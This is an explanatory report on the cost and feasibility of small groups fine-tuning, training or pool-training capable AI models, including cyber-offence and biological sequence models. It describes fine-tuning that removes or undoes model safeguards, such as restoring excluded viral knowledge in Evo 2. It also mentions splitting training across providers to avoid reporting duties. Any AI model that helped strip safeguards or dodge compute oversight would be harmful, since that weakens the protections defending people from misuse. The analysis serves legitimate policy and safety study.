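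Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses in long tasks. The model misjudged how long its commands would take, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. It had already received extensive training for such work before release, so a few hundred more puzzles made little difference.

The study probably overstates what most small developers could have done with gpt-oss. Few have OpenAI's training software, private data or staff, and fewer have millions of dollars to spend on a single model. In other respects it may understate the danger, because the training sets were small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and the team gave the model only basic tools. The team also didn't try further pre-training on biology. That might not have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well as a comparable OpenAI model trained on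 about twice as much biology text.

The comparison with rival open-weight models is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss and measured the others as released, which underestimates what an attacker could get from them. OpenAI also had a stake in the results, since it used them in deciding to publish the weights.

The finding about cybersecurity is now out of date. In 2025, OpenAI could use o3 as a point of comparison and say that no model it had evaluated came near its "High" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI now places GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above that. With its safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Astra is a closed model, but the open-weight models that small developers start from have improved too. Weak planning and persistence held gpt-oss back, and these are skills that AI companies have since worked hardest to improve. An attacker who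 repeated the experiment today would start with a much better model. Wallace and colleagues warned that, at the rate of progress in 2025, even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level.

### What it took to make GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so the differences between them show how much additional training can now achieve. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a similar test, the number of tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

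The training relied on many environments, simulated workspaces where the model attempts a task and receives a score. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai's staff could not build enough of them, so the company had AI agents build many. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than Z.ai intended.

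Z.ai trained the model on a wide range of long tasks, mostly in software engineering, and its cyber skill improved along with its other skills. OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss, which was poor at long tasks, on a narrow set of security puzzles. The contrast suggests that general skill at long tasks matters more for cyberattacks than practice on attacks alone, although the two base models differ so much that it is hard to be sure.

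Z.ai has not said what the training cost, but a rough sum gives a sense of scale. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. On Z.ai's own coding test, it writes about 75,000 tokens per task. Reinforcement learning takes roughly ten operations per active parameter per token, so 100,000 attempts of that length would need:

10 × (4 × 10^10) × 75,000 × 100,000 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

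At 30% of an H100's peak speed, this comes to about 2,800 chip-hours. Zhou and colleagues give $3.49 an hour as the median rental price for a chip of this class in October 2026, so the total cost is about $10,000. The true figure could be several times higher, because chips run well below 30% while a model writes long answers and because the estimate excludes the text the model reads. Even a million attempts might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 27 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026). By the same arithmetic, with six operations instead of ten, that would cost over $20 million.

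The minimum hardware depends on how much memory training needs. Training every parameter would take about 12,000 gigabytes of memory, or around 150 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost roughly $13,000 a day. With LoRA and one byte per frozen parameter, the model would fit on one machine with eight H200 chips, but training would be much slower.

A funded start-up could therefore pay for the chips, but it would have more trouble getting the training environments and the people to run them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argues that a company cannot simply copy environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from a rival's model. He attributes Z.ai's success largely to an unusually skilled team with close ties to Tsinghua University, where the GLM series began in 2021. He also reports a growing trade in ready-made environments, which a smaller company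 could buy. The agents that helped Z.ai build its own environments are available to others too. A start-up with experienced engineers and several hundred thousand dollars might manage a similar improvement in one narrow area, but this still looks out of reach for an informal group or a lone hobbyist.

Few people outside Z.ai seem to have fine-tuned GLM-5.3. Its model card shows 410,074 downloads in a month, but only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 compressed ones. People may have trained others privately, but most users have little reason to repeat Z.ai's work because the company has already released the result.

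## What can a small group train from scratch on rented computers?

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to pay for the pre-training, which comes free with a downloaded model. For around $50, a hobbyist can train a chatbot about as good as OpenAI's best model of 2019. In January 2026, a start-up with about 30 employees released, after spending about $20 million, a useful general-purpose model that did not match the best open-weight models. In biology, however, academic groups have built leading models with a small fraction of the computation used for a frontier language model.

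### What a given amount of computation costs

In a well-run pre-training job, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its theoretical maximum. One chip-hour therefore yields about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP:

chip-hours ≈ training FLOP ÷ (1.44 × 10^18)

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. What a customer pays depends on the seller and the contract. In mid-October, an index of completed deals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price to $4.50, as reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. At a round $3 an hour, the costs are:

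| Training FLOP | H100 chip-hours | Cost | Time on 512 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7,000 | $21,000 | 14 hours |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $210,000 | 6 days |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million | 8 weeks |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $21 million | 18 months |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $210 million | 15 years |

A research grant could cover the first row or two, and a funded start-up could pay for the third. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in three months would take about 32,000 chips, more than any small developer could rent.

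Rents fell for years, making every row of the table cheaper. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the rent for an H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and about $2.80 two years later. The fall stopped in 2026. The price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips for immediate hire, which suit a group with a single project, were sold out from February to April. Prices also change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that H100 rents rose 22% in the month to early September. For now, the shortage probably keeps more small groups out of large-scale training than any law does, but it will ease if chip supply catches up.

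### What real projects got for their money

*nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), at the low end of the scale, is free software that takes a language model through every stage of training on one rented machine with eight H100s. It takes about two hours and $48 to produce a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy describes using the model as "a bit like talking to a kindergartener". The software is a good way to learn how models work, but it is of little use for anything dangerous.

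A small model meant for real use costs far more to train. In the Interconnects interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Nathan Lambert recalled that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, took about eleven days to train a one-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $100,000.

Lambert's guests, from the San Francisco start-up Arcee AI, had just finished a much bigger project. Arcee had specialised in fine-tuning other companies' models, for which 64 H100s were enough. In July 2025 it decided to train a large model of its own. It first trained two smaller ones, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, then released the first version of Trinity Large in January 2026. Arcee says the three Trinity models and an earlier small one cost $20 million in total, covering computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. VentureBeat attributes the whole sum to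 Trinity Large's final training run, but Arcee's account is more credible on this point.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a "mixture-of-experts" design. Most of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

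6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

By the formula for chip-hours, this would cost less than $3 million. The real run took 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and, according to The Decoder, 33 days. The formula does well for nanochat and badly for the Trinity models:

| Model | Training FLOP | H100-hours by formula | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 4 × 10^19 | 28 | 16 to 24 (H100) |
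| Trinity Nano | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | about 370,000 (H200) |
| Trinity Mini | 1.8 × 10^23 | 125,000 | about 550,000 (H200) |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 920,000 | about 1.6 million (B300) |

The totals for Nano and Mini may be somewhat too high, because Arcee started both on smaller clusters. Even so, the gap is large, especially since a B300 is about twice as fast as the older chips. A mixture-of-experts model needs fewer operations, but its chips spend more time moving data and waiting for one another. The B300s were also so new that much of the software did not yet support them properly, and the data centre had to shut them down for a couple of days to fix bugs. The costs in the table are therefore minimums, and a small team should expect to pay several times as much. At the late-November rent of $10.85 an hour for a B300, repeating Trinity Large's final run would cost about $18 million.

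Trinity Large was a respectable model but not a leading one. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said the team had aimed to match the base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which was already out when the project began. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports a score of 63% for the first release on the GPQA Diamond science test, and Atkins reported about 75% for a version with more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.2, released a few months later, scored 91% when CAISI tested it. Such projects lag partly because a team that needs six months to build a model has to fix its design, and usually its target, at the start.

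Prime Intellect, which managed Arcee's clusters, took a cheaper route with its own model. It had access to hundreds of chips but still found it better to build on another company's weights. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes using up to 512 H200s for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model. The resulting model scored 88% on a 2025 mathematics competition and beat Z.ai's own finished version by eight points on a coding test. Z.ai did the pre-training, although people sometimes list INTELLECT-3 among models that small companies have trained themselves.

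Arcee shows that the line between small and large developers can be unclear. Thirteen of its employees worked on Trinity every day. The company had $30 million when it began and spent about two-thirds of it on the models, according to Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. It was then a small developer risking its survival on one project, though two specialist companies supplied much of the data and computing expertise. In September 2026, investors valued it at more than $1 billion and reportedly put in at least $150 million, so it is hard to call it small now. The academic teams and hobbyists in the first two rows of the cost table are clearly still small.

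### Why the same ability gets cheaper

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy's software can match GPT-2 with about 16 chip-hours instead of 5,376, and each chip-hour costs $3 instead of $8. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. Karpathy made that estimate when the run still took three hours.

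Better hardware accounts for part of this. An H100's rated speed is about eight times that of the chips OpenAI used. The remaining factor of roughly 40 comes from better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips, a gain of about 1.7 times a year over seven years.

Estimates for larger models are much higher. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many tests on a common scale and estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The older estimate that Kembery cites, a halving every 8.4 months, works out at 2.7 times a year. Starting from a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today, three years of progress would lead to very different prices, even with rents unchanged:

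| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Cost at $3 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | $96,000 |
| 2.7 times | 5.1 × 10^23 | $1.1 million |
| 1.7 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |

A university department could afford the first price but not the last. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason for the spread. It found that some of the most important improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so progress for small models has been much slower than the usual estimates suggest. If so, a small group should not count on the sixfold rate, which researchers measured mostly on models from large companies.

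Some of the saving also comes from work not counted in the small developer's total. Trinity's data partner, DatologyAI, used existing language models to write over eight trillion tokens of training text, mostly by rephrasing good web pages. The rule of six operations per parameter per token excludes the computation used to write this text and to train the models that wrote it.

Forecasts of this kind also assume that outsiders learn the better methods, and for pre-training they largely have. Arcee's team spent about two months choosing a design from published research. It adopted Muon, a training algorithm that reaches a given quality in fewer steps, because Moonshot had just used it successfully in a Kimi model. The team also adapted a DeepSeek method for sharing work among the model's expert subnetworks, and built on open-source training software. Nanochat's largest improvement came from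 switching to a dataset Nvidia had published, which cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

Outsiders know less about post-training than about pre-training. Lambert, who works on post-training professionally, said he was unsatisfied with how little he knew about its core trade-offs. Atkins said Arcee's reinforcement learning still needed a lot of work. Arcee learned a lot from Chinese companies that publish their methods along with their weights. If those companies became more secretive, large developers would keep getting more efficient, and small ones would benefit from those gains later or not at all.

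### Small groups gain access while large ones move ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone who could already afford to train a model can train a better one.

If training becomes ten times more efficient, a group with $200,000 can train a model that used to cost $2 million, while a company with $200 million can train one that would have cost $2 billion. The company still has a thousand times as much effective computing power. This advantage grows if the company also raises its budget, as the leading companies have done every year.

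Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. This gives society some warning if these companies test their models and share what they find. Governments can use the time to build defences or, for especially dangerous abilities, to try to slow their spread. But that time is limited, because training a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, which lets more groups do it (the access effect).

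The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long the warning might last. For the cost of training a model to fall from $200 million to $200,000, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 1,000. This would take just under four years at the sixfold rate, about seven years at 2.7 times a year and 13 years at 1.7 times. By contrast, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in the government tests of 2026. Small developers therefore get dangerous abilities from general-purpose models much sooner by downloading the models than by training them. If every company stopped publishing weights, the access effect would still eventually give small groups these abilities, but defenders would have years to prepare instead of months.

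It is less clear that the large companies' lead will protect anyone. If returns to scale diminish, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes, the performance effect weakens and small developers narrow the gap. Even a large lead protects people from attackers with weaker models only if companies use their stronger models for defence, not just to sell products such as office software.

### Data, staff and failed runs

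Paying for chips does not guarantee a good model, because the training data also matters. Arcee relied on DatologyAI for its data, and Lambert thought a team using the best fully open dataset instead would get somewhat worse results. Public datasets are good enough for a research model but too small for a training run the size of Trinity Large's.

Experienced people are scarcer still. Arcee's staff had trained only one small model from scratch before Trinity, and they treated Mini as a rehearsal that would expose problems cheaply, but it did not expose all of them. Trinity Large's training began well, with graphs like those of the smaller models, but after about a trillion tokens the router stopped spreading work properly among the model's experts. The staff spent the first ten days repairing a series of failures.

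Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the balancing method. Each expert has a number, called a bias, that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. The standard method raises the bias of an expert that has received too little work and lowers the bias of one that has received too much. It changes the bias by the same amount even when the imbalance is tiny, so the biases keep overshooting. Arcee made the changes smaller as the work evened out, and also smoothed them over time. With this and other repairs, the run finished without further trouble, but one run is not enough to show which repair was responsible.

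A large company would expect such problems and could start again. A small team without spare computing power risks total failure, and so it also avoids improvements that might go wrong. At the late-November rent, ten days on 2,048 B300s would cost over $5 million, a quarter of what Arcee spent on all its models. "We don't have infinite retries," the company wrote. It gave up possible savings, for example, by deciding against a faster, less precise form of arithmetic because it was already trying too many new things at once.

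AI research agents could ease some of these constraints. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

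That is a large saving for a small team in the part of the work where it has least experience. If good human researchers would need $1 million of trial runs to settle a design, an equally good result might cost about $435,000. Something similar may already be happening on a small scale in the nanochat project. RepoPilot lists the project's later records, down to 1.65 hours, under the label "autoresearch", which suggests that an automated search found the improvements.

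But better experiments do not make the final run much cheaper, and short research problems may be a poor guide to failures like Arcee's, which appeared only at full size. Large companies also have the same agents, often before anyone else, and far more chips for them to use. Agents therefore probably strengthen both effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. They help most with projects that need much expertise but little computation, such as the $20,000 runs in the first row of the cost table.

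### Biological models need much less computation

Some of the most valuable models of that size are biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or proteins much as language models learn from text. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and a protein is a chain of 20 kinds of amino acid. Both are usually written as strings of letters. By learning to predict missing or following letters, a model learns which sequences are likely to work in a living cell. Scientists use these models to predict whether a mutation is harmful, or to design new proteins for drugs and industrial processes.

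Academic groups can lead here because decades of publicly funded research have put enormous numbers of sequences online, and because knowledge of biology matters more than having a huge cluster. *Sequence Modeling and Design from Molecular to Genome Scale with Evo* (Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, 2024) introduced Evo, a model with seven billion parameters trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. By the usual rule, training it took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $26,000 at late-2026 rents. In 2025, King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people and may help treat infections that resist antibiotics.

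The largest biological models are no longer so cheap to train. Evo 2, built by the nonprofit Arc Institute and partners including Nvidia, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Trinity Large used, and would cost at least $4.7 million at the same rental prices. Academic scientists led the work, but few academic teams could obtain that much computing power alone.

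President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP for most models, and above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was lower because a specialised model can raise concerns about biological weapons with relatively little computation. At late-2026 rental prices, a run at the general threshold would cost about $210 million and one at the biological threshold about $210,000, so some university laboratories could afford a run that the order would have covered. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

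Even the lower computing threshold was a crude way to identify risky models. It would have covered Evo 2 but missed the original Evo, although King and colleagues later used the Evo family to design working viruses. A threshold low enough to include Evo would also have caught many harmless projects. Biological risk depends more on whether a model learned from plant proteins or dangerous viruses than on its size, and the amount of computation does not show which data was used.

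Safeguards for these models are rare. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any. Training a model to refuse requests helps little, because most biological models continue or complete a sequence rather than take requests in ordinary language. Some developers therefore leave hazardous material out of the training data. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on them as a result. The start-up EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some toxins from the training data for the small open version of its protein model ESM3, and did not publish the weights of the largest version.

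Leaving data out works better than training a model to refuse, because fine-tuning can't uncover an ability the model never learned. But someone who has the missing data can train the model on it later. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its makers had excluded and restored part of the missing predictive ability. The restored ability was modest, and predicting a property of a virus is still far from making one. However, the experiment shows that the protection depends on how easily others can get the data.

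That is the reasoning behind proposals to control the data itself. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes sorting biological data into security levels. Most would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the small part that would most help a model to predict or design dangerous traits. The plan is most likely to work for new experimental results that link a pathogen's genes to its behaviour, because these are expensive to produce and come from a limited number of laboratories. It can do little about sequences that have been public for years. It would also create some obstacles for people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks, so much depends on how narrowly the authorities define the restricted levels and how quickly they approve legitimate users.

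## Can a capable model be trained over the internet on pooled computers?

A group that cannot afford to rent a cluster can try to assemble one from other people's machines over the internet. So far this has worked only for models well behind the frontier. The largest pooled run known by December 2026 used about $1 million worth of computation at late-2026 rents and produced a language model roughly as good as one Meta released in 2023. Engineers have largely overcome the slowness of ordinary internet connections but have had less success gathering enough machines.

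### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* defines decentralised training, in the strict sense, as training with no central coordinator. No run so far fully meets this definition, because every one has had some kind of operator, but people commonly call a run decentralised if its machines belong to many independent owners.

Large companies can already do distributed training well, linking their own sites to train a single model. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of its single-site speed. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites joined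 by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

Small developers gain little from decentralized training of frontier models, because it takes huge data centres and dedicated cables. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about it overstated, since only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread across many sites.

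### The bandwidth problem

In ordinary training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of data. After every batch, the groups average their corrections to the weights, so the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, the whole step can take less than a second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits a second. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters. If each correction takes 32 bits and every machine has to both send and receive the full set, one update takes:

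2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates. If pooled computers had to exchange data over the internet after each update, and each exchange took about eight days, the run would last about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters, which is far too small to be very capable.

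### Training apart and averaging later

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. It works in rounds:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference records everything the machine changed during the round.
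4. The machines exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every machine applies the average to the starting weights. This is the outer step, and it makes all the copies identical again.

In its simplest form, the outer step is:

new weight = old weight − α × average difference

The operator chooses α, which sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three machines finish the round with 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91. The weight fell by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, an average of 0.06, so if α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.94.

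DiLoCo could run up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. In Epoch AI's example, that reduces 5,000 years to about ten. Quality drops because the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging models that have learned different things gives a slightly worse result than training one model on all the data together.

### Sending less, and sending it in the background

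The machines can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI trained this way. Out of every 4,096 numbers in its difference, each participant sent only the 64 largest. It rounded each one to two bits and used 12 more bits to record its position. The saving is:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146 times

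Each machine kept a running total of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's difference. A small correction that kept recurring would therefore build up until it was large enough to send.

In each round of 30 inner steps, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run that trained a model one-seventh the size. Lidin and colleagues report their figures for connections of at most 500 megabits a second, but downloading 20 compressed updates of about two gigabytes each over one such connection would take around ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The participants probably had faster connections, or the limit applied to each chip.

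Machines can also save time by communicating while their chips keep training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research did this for Pluralis-8B, which it trained in May and June 2026, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged just 5% of their weights in the background. Each machine had trained further by the time an average arrived, so overwriting its weights would have erased that progress. Instead, it added to its current weights the difference between the average and the weights it had sent.

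Large companies can adopt these methods too. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a version of DiLoCo that keeps training when a whole group of chips fails, and tested it with its Gemma 4 models. The methods would also make it easier to split a job among cloud providers to avoid reporting duties.

### Splitting the model across machines

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the entire model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 gigabytes of memory. Each participant in the Covenant run therefore needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so owners of gaming computers could not take part.

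Pooled computers can train a capable model over the internet if the operator splits the model among them. In pipeline training, each machine holds a few of the model's layers. It processes a piece of text and passes the result to a machine holding the next layers, and the corrections later travel back along the same path. Pluralis-8B had seven of these groups of layers, called stages. Without compression, the machines would have had to send 671 megabits across each boundary between stages for every 4,096-token piece of text, which takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that a much smaller set of numbers could represent each result exactly, which reduced this traffic a hundredfold.

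Pipeline training becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* trains each block of a model's layers separately, with no corrections passing between blocks. In a simulation of a slow network, the model learned as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived on time, but much worse when fewer than about 60% did. The experiments used a tiny model that predicted text one byte at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would work for a capable one.

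### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many computers than pre-training because much of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, contributors download the weights, generate answers and send them back for scoring. A separate group of chips trains the model on the scored answers and periodically publishes new weights. The contributors' copies are often two to five updates old.

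Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a downloadable reasoning model. More than 800 machines took part, and Epoch AI reports that those generating answers used four times as much computation as those doing the training. But the finished model may have been no better than QwQ-32B. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which it seemed to do worse, though the cause could have been a general flaw in the reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3.

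Even so, this is probably the most useful form of pooling for a small developer, because contributors do not need to exchange corrections with one another.

### The price in efficiency

Low-communication methods use more computation to reach the same quality. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo node to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, the penalty for 10,000 nodes is:

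1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

A pooled run of that size would need about six times as much computation as a run in one data centre. This estimate extrapolates a long way from eight nodes, and newer methods may do better. Splitting a model across machines would also reduce the extra computation, because the same number of machines would hold fewer full copies.

Slow and unreliable hardware also makes training less efficient. For each unit of computing power in the pool, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run on H100s in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues also found that the model learned almost as well as a reference model trained on a dedicated cluster with the same compressed design and partial averaging. This comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not measure how much the compression reduced quality.

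### What pooled runs have produced

The table compares four pooled pre-training runs with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way. Most of the FLOP figures come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
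| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | not reported |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Sources disagree about which pooled run is the largest, mainly because they date from different times. Covenant-72B was still in training in December 2025, when Epoch AI named INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter Pluralis model as the largest. Covenant-72B has since overtaken them in size and computation. Pluralis-8B came later but used only about a fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-2 is the largest pooled reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI lists, but Alibaba had done its pre-training.

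Covenant-72B is the first of these models to be competitive with a well-known model of its size. It beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the computation, though it did worse on some tests of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Covenant AI used newer public datasets and finished training on a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, so the result does not rule out a loss of quality from pooling.

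Covenant-72B is weak by 2026 standards. After fine-tuning, it solved 26% of the problems on a test of competition mathematics, whereas GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored almost 99% on a harder test. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B impressive but "a long way from the frontier", because it used about 160 chips at a time and frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

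So far, pooling has given small groups little computing power that they could not have rented. The pool behind Pluralis-8B drew on 330 contributors' machines over 40 days, but at any moment it was about as fast as 40 H100s. Renting H100s to do the same computation would have cost roughly $64,000. A large donation can provide more computing power. Marin, an open research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September 2026 on chips donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By the usual rule, that run takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

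### Could pooled training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years (Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half). This forecast depends on whether pooled training can keep growing that fast.

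Epoch AI looked at two precedents for how large a pool might become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4's generation of models. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025. From these, Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

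The runs published since then support that conclusion. If pooled training had grown 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, the largest run would have reached about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used one-fiftieth of that. The record has grown about eightfold in two years, or less than threefold a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models. A large unpublished run could mean that growth has been faster. But the earlier trend began with very small projects, which are easy to outgrow.

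Both precedents also seem to overstate how much training pooled computers could do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that Folding@home's speed does not carry over directly to AI training, because protein simulation is such a different kind of work. If each of Folding@home's 280,000 graphics processors counted as a DiLoCo node, the same extrapolation would give an efficiency penalty of about 12, and the run would be equivalent to only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre. That is slightly more than Arcee used for Trinity Large.

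Bitcoin shows that payment can attract enormous resources, but its work is easier to verify because anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, explains that training has no equally easy check, partly because machines round numbers slightly differently and so get different results from the same calculation. A contributor could therefore send made-up corrections and still collect the reward. Long suggests requiring a deposit from contributors, which they lose if a spot check shows they cheated.

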